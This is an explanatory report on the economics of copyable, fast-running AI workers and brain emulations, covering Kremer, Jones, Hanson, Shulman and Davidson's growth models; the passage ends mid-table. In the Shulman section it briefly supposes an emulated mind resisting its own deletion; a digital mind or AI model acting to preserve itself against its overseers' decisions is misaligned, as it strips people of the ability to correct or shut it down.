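# Copyable, fast-running AI workers and the link between labor supply and human population

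## How the number of people and the speed of thought have limited growth

An AI worker, also called an agent or a copy, is one running session of an AI model doing a task that an employer might otherwise pay a person to do. Economists care about AI workers because they could add to the labor supply, the total work available to an economy from people and from any machines that can replace them. For most of history, labor came from people, so the supply grew only as fast as families could raise and teach children. That takes about two decades per worker, and workers thought at roughly the same speed as their ancestors.

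This report examines the claim that AI workers would end both limits. On this view, once an AI system can do a job, its owner can add workers as fast as they can add chips, and each worker can think faster than a person. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist whose growth models recur throughout this debate, described "Billions of virtual research assistants, running 100x faster than us" in his lecture slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), as one scenario alongside "business as usual". Copying and greater speed could each happen without the other. A thousand workers at human speed would greatly help with a job that splits into a thousand pieces, but they would barely help with one in which each step depends on the one before.

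A trained AI model can be copied because it is stored as a file. Training adjusts the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. This takes an enormous amount of compute, the computing capacity of chips, but anyone who loads the finished file onto another set of chips has a second system with every skill of the first, without further training. Running the model to produce output is called inference, and the output comes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. One loaded file can serve many sessions at once, so the number of AI workers depends on how much compute goes to inference and hardly at all on how many files exist. Ordinary software can also be copied, but a copied spreadsheet still needs an accountant to use it, whereas a copied AI worker would do the accountant's job.

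### Inputs that an economy can build and inputs that it cannot

Economists call an input accumulable if investing output produces more of it. A steel company can spend part of its earnings on another furnace, but it cannot use them to produce another generation of engineers soon enough to matter to the company. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the theory, start from this asymmetry between capital, which accumulates along with output, and labor, which does not.

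How much the asymmetry matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of machines to labor that firms use when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. Suppose one unit of machines and one unit of labor, equally important, make one unit of output, and the machines then increase tenfold while labor stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to about 1.8 and can never exceed 2, however many machines are added. With an elasticity of exactly 1, output rises to about 3.2 and keeps rising with more machines, but always more slowly than the number of machines to maintain. If machines replace labor perfectly, output rises to 5.5 and then grows almost in proportion to the machines.

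Trammell and Korinek put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than 1. At that level, the scarcer input limits output, and adding machines alone cannot sustain growth. Rich countries have kept growing because technology has raised the value of an hour of labor by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution. That technology consists of ideas, which so far have come from people.

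### More people, more ideas

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer based a theory of nearly all of human history on this dependence. He began from the observation that inventing something costs the same however many people use it. Economists call ideas nonrival because one person's use of an idea, such as the plow, doesn't prevent anyone else from using it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions, and everyone in it can use all of them.

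Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that, in a poor world, better technology ends up increasing the population instead of making people richer. Technology grows at the rate g × p, where p is population and g is research productivity per person. Population grows at 1/(1−α) times the rate of technology, where 1−α is the weight of land in production. Population therefore grows at the rate g × p/(1−α), which rises with the number of people. This is much faster than exponential growth, in which the growth rate stays constant.

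The long record fits surprisingly well. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year from 200,000 B.C. to 10,000 B.C., by 0.037 percent a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 percent a year from the year 1 to 1600. In the 1960s it grew by 2 percent a year. The prehistoric estimates are rough, but Kremer found the same pattern in three other data sets. Still, two series that both grow faster and faster will correlate whatever the cause, and Kremer accepted that some other variable might conceivably explain the match.

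The more interesting test therefore compares places. Around 10,000 B.C., melting ice raised the seas, flooding the land bridges and leaving several populations almost isolated from one another for more than eleven thousand years. If people everywhere started with similar technology and population density, the larger territories began with more people and, on Kremer's account, should have advanced faster. The table gives his figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact.

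| Region | Land area (km²) | Population | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | about 680 | 0 | 0 |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked the mainland's boomerangs and spear-throwers and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Four inhabited regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer put the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

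Those odds are stronger evidence against luck than against a rival cause. Bigger landmasses tend to have more species worth domesticating and a wider range of climates, and five cases are too few to separate those advantages from the advantage of having more inventors. The model also predicts the ranking of population densities better than their sizes. When Kremer tuned it to match the Old World's density, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometer, about a sixth of the figure in the table. He suggested several reasons, including differences in land quality and the error of treating the Old World as one connected region when so little crossed the Sahara. The test makes it hard to believe that technology advances at a pace unrelated to population, but it doesn't establish how strong the link is.

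This pattern ended after the 1960s, when population growth leveled off. Kremer's explanation is that people became richer once technology got far enough ahead of population, and people with high incomes have fewer children. A larger population still produces more ideas, but those ideas no longer make the population grow.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Kremer's simplest model has another difficulty with the modern world. It implies that growth should speed up whenever the number of researchers rises, and the number of researchers has risen enormously while growth has not sped up. Semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones introduced in the 1990s, deals with this by letting ideas get harder to find. Its central equation is

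growth rate of ideas = δ L^λ A^(−β)

where L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of ideas and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is the return to adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much; below 1 they duplicate one another's work, an effect that Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls stepping on toes. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β above zero, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last.

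Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this in many cases, and *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) reviews their results. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort by the end of the period they studied as it had in the early 1970s. Even so, chips are an easy case, with β at about 0.2, compared with around 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans and about 3 for the US economy as a whole if λ is 1.

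Now let the number of researchers grow at a steady rate n. For ideas to grow at a constant rate too, the right-hand side of the equation has to stay constant, so the rise in L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). The first grows at λn. The second shrinks at β times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives

steady growth rate of ideas = λn/β

If λ = 1 and β = 3, ideas grow by 1 percent a year when the number of researchers grows by 3 percent a year, and by a third of 1 percent when it grows by 1 percent. If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate of ideas falls gradually toward zero, although researchers keep producing new ideas.

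The long-run growth rate does not depend on the constant δ or the absolute number of researchers, so a one-time increase in researchers has a level effect rather than a growth effect. Suppose ideas are growing at 1 percent a year and a government permanently doubles the number of researchers. Growth jumps to 2 percent, falls to 1.5 percent after about 14 years, and eventually returns to 1 percent. The country permanently has 26 percent more ideas than it would otherwise have had (the cube root of 2 is 1.26). Raising the growth rate permanently would require a permanently faster increase in the number of researchers.

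Faster thinking would affect the equation differently from a larger headcount. With λ at 0.75, a value Jones also considers, a hundred times as many researchers produce ideas only about 32 times as fast, because much of their work is duplicated. If everything about research instead ran a hundred times faster, a century's discoveries would arrive in a year, with no extra duplication. This comparison favors speed, because it assumes that experiments and deliveries accelerate along with thinking. A one-time speedup would also be a level effect. The question has hardly come up for human researchers, because instruments and computers have made them more productive without making their brains run faster.

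Level effects can last a long time, as the American record shows. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Jones attributes roughly 0.5 points of that growth to more education, 0.2 to a larger share of people in work, 0.7 to a larger share of workers doing research, 0.3 to better use of talent (chiefly through less discrimination against women and Black Americans), and 0.3 to a growing population. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and several of the entries are guesses. Every source except population growth has a ceiling, since people can't spend more than their whole lives in school and research can't employ more than the whole workforce. Once those sources run out, growth falls to λn/β, about 0.3 percent a year.

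### A shrinking population

Even that remainder requires a growing population. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) solves the same equation for a population that shrinks at a steady rate and finds that the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling. If ideas are growing by 1 percent a year today and population falls by 1 percent a year, income per person levels off at only 1.6 to 1.9 times today's level, depending on the values of λ and β. In older models where ideas do not get harder to find, the ceiling is 2.7 times today's income. Living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet. A constant population, even a small one, avoids this outcome because it keeps adding ideas without limit, though ever more slowly.

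A shrinking population is plausible. Jones cites fertility of 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain, while a stable population needs slightly more than two. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the chance that world population peaks this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. In its central projection, population rises from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s (Foxen 2024, *Growing or shrinking?*). A newer paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick puts the peak at 2056 and estimates that global fertility is already below replacement (Aris 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

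These limits need not slow growth soon, because the stock of ideas approaches its ceiling slowly. In Jones's examples, it takes 85 to 133 years to get halfway. The world also has many more potential researchers. Fewer than 10 million people do research full time, or one or two in every thousand. Jones estimates that multiplying their number by three to seven as China, India and other countries develop would eventually raise incomes by 44 to 91 percent, a large gain in the level of income but not a permanent increase in its growth rate. In this framework, AI workers are attractive because chips could replace people in L, so n would no longer depend on birth rates.

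### Two percent as a base rate

Forecasters who doubt that much will change usually start from the fact that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for some 150 years, through electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. They treat 2 percent as a base rate, a past frequency used as a first guess about a new case. If all those inventions left the trend unchanged, the next one may well do the same. Timothy Taylor, the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's latest essay, makes this argument in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has continued at 2 percent.

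Professional forecasts stay close to past growth rates. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was for US output to grow 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines of 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. These figures are for total output, so they are not directly comparable with the 2 percent for income per person. Economists gave historical base rates among their reasons. The survey also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how very capable AI would affect an economy, and less from different views of how fast AI would improve.

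There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the base rate. Trammell and Korinek point out that constant growth is a recent anomaly, since the world economy clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution, and Kremer's population figures show acceleration over a much longer period. Jones's accounting suggests that the steadiness was partly accidental, because several temporary boosts happened to add up to about the same total each decade. He also raises the possibility that each great invention kept growth from slowing, in which case AI may only sustain 2 percent growth for a while longer.

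Each invention on the list automated some tasks and left people to do the rest, so the 150 years are strong evidence about partial automation but little evidence about machines that can replace the worker altogether. In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects weak links, the necessary tasks that stay slow or expensive, to delay it. Growth theorists use "explosive growth" to mean something like 30 percent a year or more, about ten times today's rate for the world economy. When Karger and colleagues asked experts to suppose that AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts' forecast for US growth rose to around 4 percent.

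## An economy of emulated human brains

The economist Robin Hanson worked out how copyable workers would affect wages and growth long before any AI worker existed. He had spent nine years in AI research and doubted that programmers would soon write software as capable as a person, so he expected the first copyable workers to be copies of people. A whole-brain emulation, or em, is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain finely enough to identify each small part, such as a synapse (a connection between two nerve cells), modeling how each part responds to its inputs, and connecting the models as the parts are connected in the brain. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compares this to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how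 the program works.

### The contract lawyer and her copies

In Hanson's example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an em who practices contract law. The copy would have her skills and memories but none of her property, so it would have to live on its earnings. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living. When wages are high, the copy can pay for its own hardware. Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year and an em needs $10,000 a year for its computer, power and whatever else makes life tolerable. A lender can buy the computer, the copy can repay the loan with interest, and both gain.

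The same calculation applies to each further copy. Copying stays profitable until there are so many contract lawyers that their pay has fallen close to the lowest amount this em will accept, here $10,000. By then many of the earlier contract lawyers have lost their jobs, although more contract lawyers are working than ever, a large share of them copies of this em. The same process would be slower in trades where no em has experience, because copies would also have to borrow money to pay for their training.

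The argument holds even if most people would refuse to work for so little. It requires only a few capable ems who will accept low pay, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay high. These ems would make the most copies, and each copy starts with the attitudes of its original, so the typical em would soon think a hard life worth living. Hanson compares this to Darwinian selection, which changes human values slowly because each human generation takes decades. Ems could multiply as fast as factories could build computers for them. Pay would then approach subsistence, which for an em is mainly the cost of the hardware and power it runs on.

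Total wealth would rise, and most of the gain would go to people who own land, buildings, company shares and the loans. A person with a typical mix of those assets could stop working and still get richer, but someone whose only asset is the ability to work would lose nearly everything. Hanson therefore advised people to diversify, and thought governments would do better to tax ems and compensate the losers than to ban copying. He conceded that political systems often fail to make such deals.

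### Machines that raise wages before they lower them

In 1998 Hanson turned the argument into a growth model, which he set out in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, K is ordinary capital (including education) and M is ordinary computers. The new element is that L = H + U, where H is human labor and U is labor by machines that can do whatever a person does, whether ems or equally capable AI. Hanson fixes three trends in advance: technology improves, the human population grows and computers get cheaper, each at a steady rate. He also assumes that the three exponents add up to less than 1, so that doubling every input less than doubles output.

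While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine labor and U is zero. Falling computer prices then help workers. Firms buy more ordinary computers, output rises, and the wage rises in proportion to output per person. At this stage machines complement labor, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. The turning point comes when computers are so cheap that one running a machine worker earns as much as one doing ordinary computing, and no particular invention marks it. From then on, wages must fall with computer prices, because if they fell more slowly, owners could profit by adding machine workers. If computer prices halve every two years, so do wages.

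A more detailed version ranks jobs by how large an advantage people have over computers, and computers first take over the jobs where that advantage is smallest. The change could still be quick. Suppose the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th, computer prices halve every two years, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Computers would then go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years.

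In the long run, the simple model gives

growth rate of output = (a + αh + γc) / (1 − β − γ)

where a is the growth rate of technology, h is that of the human population and c is the rate at which computers get cheaper. When machines replace labor, the term with h disappears and α is added to γ, because labor has become one more thing that computers do. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. He let technology grow by 1 percent a year and population by 1.5 percent, and he halved computer prices every two years, which makes c about 35 percent. Growth is then 4.3 percent a year before the change and 45 percent after it, so the doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. The number of workers doubles even faster, in about ten months, and output per worker keeps falling.

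Almost all of this acceleration comes from the falling price of computers. If that price stays constant, the same formula gives growth of 2.9 percent before the change and 4.3 percent after it. In this model, manufacturing workers therefore leads to explosive growth only if they also get cheaper quickly. The results also depend heavily on the exponents. Raising all three by a fifth, while slowing technological progress to keep the initial growth rate the same, cuts the new doubling time to less than six months. Reserving some jobs for people, so that human labor keeps an exponent of 0.05, lengthens the doubling time to 27 months and lets human wages rise again. Hanson called his choices conservative, partly because the main version assumes that technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster.

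### A thousand originals

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, describes the economy that results from this competition among emulated brains, or ems. In the io9 interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he divided the wage for each type of job into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and any extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job. Copying makes training almost free per worker. A million-dollar education costs a dollar each when a million copies share it, so employers can train many candidates and copy only the best. Hanson expects the copies of about 1,000 people to earn most of the wages. He estimates that almost all wages will be within a factor of about four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs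 and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds.

Copies made for a single task or a single day, which Hanson calls spurs, would do most of the work. An em that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen occupies its hardware all day, whereas a spur that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work. But whatever the spur learned is lost when it ends. In his talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (2012), Hanson imagined a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the one that continues has the rest of the day off. He remembers an easy life, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of plumbing a day.

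Ems could also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that hardware cost is proportional to speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. An em that thinks twice as fast would then cost twice as much per hour but the same per thought, so speed mainly helps with coordination. In a firm of 341 people where each boss has four subordinates, the top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend much of their time in meetings. One em running at 21 times human speed could do all their jobs and would have fewer people to meet.

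Hanson thinks the typical em would run at about a thousand times human speed. If the economy doubles every month, such an em experiences 83 years between doublings, long enough for a career before its job changes beyond recognition. Because signals can't travel faster than light, ems at this speed would have to be within 15 kilometers of one another to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. In the book, greater speed does little for economic growth. This fits the assumption that an em's hardware cost is proportional to its speed, since the hardware for one em at a thousand times human speed could run a thousand ems at human speed. Growth comes mostly from factories that can produce labor as fast as they produce other capital.

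### Doubling every month

*The Age of Em* assumes that the em economy doubles every month, based on one estimate from manufacturing and one from history. The manufacturing estimate uses 3D printers, some of which can print about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could reproduce itself in a week if the other half were as quick to make, or in five weeks if that half took ten times as long.

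Hanson made the historical estimate earlier, in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He divided the past into eras of steady growth. The population of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years, that of farmers about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Hanson wrote that a similar jump would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. His own ratios give a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

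He thought machine labor was the most likely cause of another jump because every industry needs human time and attention, and wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Even a spectacular advance in farming or energy would affect only a small part of the economy. Making workers on demand accounts for a doubling or quadrupling of the growth rate. The rest of the increase has to come from cheaper computing and the faster innovation that a bigger computer industry brings.

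Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, reviewed the book on the blog Econlib and called the doubling forecast its "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, and points out that people would have to do any crucial task that ems do badly, at human speed. He considers past eras almost worthless as evidence compared with the fact that nearly all fantastic claims turn out false. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate.

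Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a skeptic could have made the same case against farming and industry. He argues that obstacles probably delayed those changes, but that people eventually overcame the obstacles and would do so again if it let one city or nation dominate the world.

That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks much faster growth is impossible, but it doesn't support one month over one year or five. Two past jumps are a small sample, and Hanson picked out the eras with hindsight. Kremer read much the same record as a smooth acceleration driven by population, with no jumps. The printer estimate depends on a guess about the half of the printer that it can't make. In 1998, Hanson projected from past growth a median date of about 2025 for a transition to an economy that doubles every one to two years. That date has passed, and the world economy still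 grows by about 3 percent a year. He had warned that the uncertainty was large, so the miss is only weak evidence against his method.

### Who gets copied

Caplan's broader complaint is that the book isn't rigorous. Hanson often reasons that because people behave a certain way in some situation, ems, being copies of people, will do the same. Caplan objects that employers would copy the most robot-like people they could find, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In a follow-up on Econlib (2016), he suggested that employers would give a few dozen copies "life-or-death incentives" to see what they could achieve, then threaten all the other copies with pain unless they matched those results. According to Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he thought that at least 90 percent of the book's details would then be wrong, and that no standard theory predicts which people employers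 would copy.

The two also disagreed about whether pain and threats make people work better. Hanson had argued in the book that employers today hardly ever use pain, which suggests that it does little for productivity. Caplan replied that free workers would quit if employers hurt them, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit, feared execution and built a bomb. Hanson answered that threats help only with the most routine physical work. He expected ems to resemble the few hundred most productive people alive, and said that nobody uses torture to motivate those people.

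The bomb is only one example, so we can't tell from it whether fear made the scientists more productive, and Hanson's evidence comes largely from workers who can leave. Whether fear raises productivity matters less for the labor supply than for the ems themselves. An enslaved em's hardware would cost its owner about as much as a free em at subsistence pay would cost an employer, which Hanson gives as a reason to think slavery would bring little extra profit.

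### Copies that act as one organization

Hanson's ems compete with one another for work. Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that many ems would cooperate completely. His 2010 paper, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related ems whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

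A superorganism would have a productivity advantage partly because it could avoid fatigue. People do their best work for only part of the day, but a superorganism could save an em in its best state, run a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterward. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output several times over for tasks that take less than an hour or so. Training offers larger gains. The superorganism could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, start the next round from those that learned best and delete the rest. An em that cared mainly about its own survival would resist these deletions.

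Deleting copies after a short time would also keep them loyal, since experience that might change their goals would have little time to do so. An organization could therefore fill an army or bureaucracy with copies of one tested and trusted mind. Where wages are already close to the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage would let such a group outbid other ems for computers. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to take over an unregulated market.

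Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that ordinary contracts would bring most of these gains. Before being copied, an em could agree that each copy will end when it can no longer cover its expenses. He also saw a drawback to restarting every copy from one saved mind. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no way to merge what they have learned, so the group would innovate less. And in both biology and business, the strong loyalty common in small groups is rare in large ones.

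Hanson and Shulman had no copies to observe. Hanson's point about learning is strong for jobs that take months to master, while Shulman's case is better for short tasks that leave the worker with nothing worth remembering. Shulman's claims about size are more speculative, because a team of identical workers can coordinate well without becoming very large.

### How far pay would fall

The claim that wages fall to subsistence matters most for the labor supply, and some doubts about it apply even if the workers aren't emulated brains. Owners keep making copies as long as an em earns more than its hardware costs to rent, but rapid copying lowers wages and raises rents. Shulman describes the two meeting somewhere in between, at a point that depends on how quickly factories can build computers. If chips are scarce, employers may keep paying a high price for labor for years, with most of the money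 going to chip owners.

Competition might also be weaker than Hanson assumes. His wage formula holds only if there are at least two productive ems for each type of job. If there were only one good em surgeon, it could charge far more than the cost of its hardware. Shulman adds that a superorganism could limit its own numbers, much as a software company limits licenses, and so keep its profits without help from the courts. That would keep the price of the best labor high until a rival came close in quality.

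Governments could set minimum wages for ems. Hanson expects employers to evade them with hidden copies, or to lose business to places without such laws. Some customers may insist on a human waiter or nurse, which would keep pay up in those jobs. These obstacles affect how far and how soon wages fall more than whether they fall. A person whose job an em can do has to work for what the em costs to hire, and if computers get cheap enough, that amount will not cover food and rent.

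### How near emulation is

Computers are still far too expensive for that. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 assessment on the forum LessWrong, estimates that running one em at human speed would take 10,000 to 40,000 AI chips comparable to Nvidia's widely used H100, mainly to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At an illustrative price of a dollar per chip-hour, the em would cost $10,000 to $40,000 an hour and could hardly undercut a contract lawyer. All the AI chips in the assessment's projection for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems.

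Nobody knows how to emulate a human brain. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap with estimates that, in Shulman's summary, suggested human emulation might be feasible by mid-century. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews progress since then. Instruments can record roughly a hundred times as much brain activity as in 2008, but no one has yet captured the individual electrical pulses of more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Researchers have made more progress on mapping and now have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit flies. The cost of mapping each neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for a roundworm to about $100 for larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation.

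The report distinguishes an emulation, which behaves like the original because the same processes happen inside it, from a simulation, which only reproduces the behavior. That distinction mattered in March 2026, when the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that a model of about 140,000 simplified neurons picked commands such as "walk forward", and separate software with walking already built in moved the legs. Replacing the brain model with a few lines of rules would have produced much the same video.

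In September 2026 Google and the research center HHMI Janelia released a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) present in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. It covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. The map includes the nerve cord that carries commands to the body, so a future model could rely less on borrowed software for walking. But nobody has uploaded a fly from this map either. A wiring diagram omits the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of each cell, as Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

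Learning may be the hardest part of brain emulation. Most brain models keep their connections fixed, so they can't form memories. An em with fixed connections might answer a question, but it couldn't learn a job. Researchers would have to follow the same synapses in a living brain to find the rules by which they change over hours and days, but the methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue.

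Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* suggests that emulations of a fly or a fish larva could arrive within years. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates a few decades for a human brain. Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when human brain emulations arrived, and in the io9 interview he extrapolated from colleagues' impressions that AI would need two to four centuries. He seems to have had the order backward, since AI models that aren't copies of anyone's brain already do paid work and no one has yet emulated a fly's brain.

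### Which steps need a human mind

In a 2012 talk, Hanson separated the conclusions that depend on emulated brains (ems) from those that hold for any factory-built machine that owners can copy and that can do most of what people do at work. Any such machine would lead to cheap training, a population explosion of workers, falling wages and much faster growth. Friendships, gossip, retirement and a taste for leisure depend on the workers being ems, who remember being human.

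Several steps of the argument are simpler for AI workers. The contract lawyer had to agree to each copy, and her wage could not fall below what she needed for a life she found tolerable. If an AI worker's owner needs no such agreement, its price can fall to the cost of running it. Spurs would bring no savings, since an AI worker needs no rest, but AI models normally run in sessions that end with the task anyway. A handful of models could replace Hanson's thousand originals. Shulman, too, made his case for copyable software in general, in a January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

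The sudden replacement of people in nearly every job is the part of the em scenario that applies least easily to AI models. Hanson's 2008 article compares tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. Ems would have about the same strengths and weaknesses as people, so most human work would form a plateau, and a small further rise would flood nearly all of it at once. AI models have a different mix of abilities. They may outdo lawyers at contracts and still fail at work that a plumber finds easy, which would leave people with the jobs that the models can't do.

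In the 1998 model, leaving some jobs to people slows growth only a little, since an exponent of 0.05 on human labor lengthens the doubling time from 18 months to 27. But the model assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, both between labor and the other inputs and among different jobs. If the elasticity were below 1, the jobs left to people would limit output much more.

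## The case that AI lets the workforce grow as fast as computing capacity

Hanson's argument would still work if people could be copied without brain scans or computers. In the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, a machine called the Duplicator instantly copies whoever walks into it. If it existed, and each copy cost something to make but started with all the original's skills and memories, a sought-after biochemist could run every experiment that she now turns down for lack of time. An economy could spend part of its output on more people, whose ideas would raise output and so pay for still more people. Kremer thought a loop like this drove growth for most of history, until richer parents began to have fewer children.

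An AI worker can be copied, and each copy costs as much as the compute it runs on. People who expect AI to transform growth argue that it would restart the feedback loop between output and the size of the workforce, with chip factories rather than families supplying the new workers.

### Restarting the loop

Davidson (2021) set out this argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. He argues that for most of the last 10,000 years, capital, technology and people were all accumulable, meaning that more output led to more of each. Doubling the number of factories and workers would double output. Doubling the stock of ideas as well would more than double it, because every factory can use all the ideas. Economists call this increasing returns, and it made growth accelerate while all three inputs were accumulating. From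 about 1880, more output no longer led to more people in the leading countries. Capital and technology could still accumulate, but the returns to those two alone were too weak to make growth accelerate, so it settled at a steady rate.

Davidson's colleague David Roodman modeled a loop in which output produces more people, whose work and research produce more output. Fitted to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 B.C., the model gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 percent, with an 80 percent range from 2034 to 2065. Davidson does not accept this as a forecast, because the model assumes that output still produces people and therefore predicts faster growth after 1900 than the world has had. But AI systems that could replace people in both production and research would restore the loop, since more output would produce more AI workers, and he thinks accelerating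 growth should then be the default expectation.

The ancient figures are weak evidence for that. They are so uncertain that they also fit a history of one or two sudden jumps, and growth rose faster around the Industrial Revolution than Roodman's own model would predict. Davidson's second argument does not rely on them. Most of the models that economists built to explain the steady growth of the last century also predict explosive growth if capital can replace labor very easily. He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is "plausible but far from certain", and he thought stagnation was plausible too.

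### Paying for labor out of output

The second argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that technology stands still and output is Y = K^0.35 L^0.65, where K is capital and L is labor. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction d of capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of capital = s (L/K)^0.65 − d

With a fixed number of workers, labor per unit of capital (L/K) falls as capital accumulates. Doubling the machines raises output by only 27 percent but doubles the wear, so eventually all saving goes to replacing worn-out machines and growth stops. Because of these diminishing returns to capital, economies have depended on new ideas to keep growing.

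If savers can buy AI workers as well as machines, and each AI worker is a perfect substitute for a person, a smaller share of savings goes to capital, but the ratio of labor to capital (L/K) no longer has to fall. Savers can keep doubling both inputs together, and output doubles each time, so the economy keeps growing even without new ideas.

Trammell and Korinek write the simplest case as Y = AK + BL, where Y is output, K is capital, L is human labor and A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Once machines do nearly all the work, growth settles at sA − d, where s is the share of output reinvested and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. If $1 million of equipment and AI workers produces $400,000 of goods a year, the owners reinvest half of that and 5 percent of the stock wears out, the stock grows by 15 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would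 require $700,000 of goods. In this model, growth need not stop, but its speed depends on how quickly chips and machines pay for themselves. If technology keeps raising A, growth speeds up every year.

The shift from human to machine labor could be abrupt even if AI workers multiply at a steady rate. In the table below, they start at 1 percent of the human workforce and their number grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of people and capital stay constant. Workforce, output and pay are relative to an economy without AI workers.

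| Year | AI workers per 100 people | Workforce | Output | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 12 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 39 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 134 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 454 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 0.55 |

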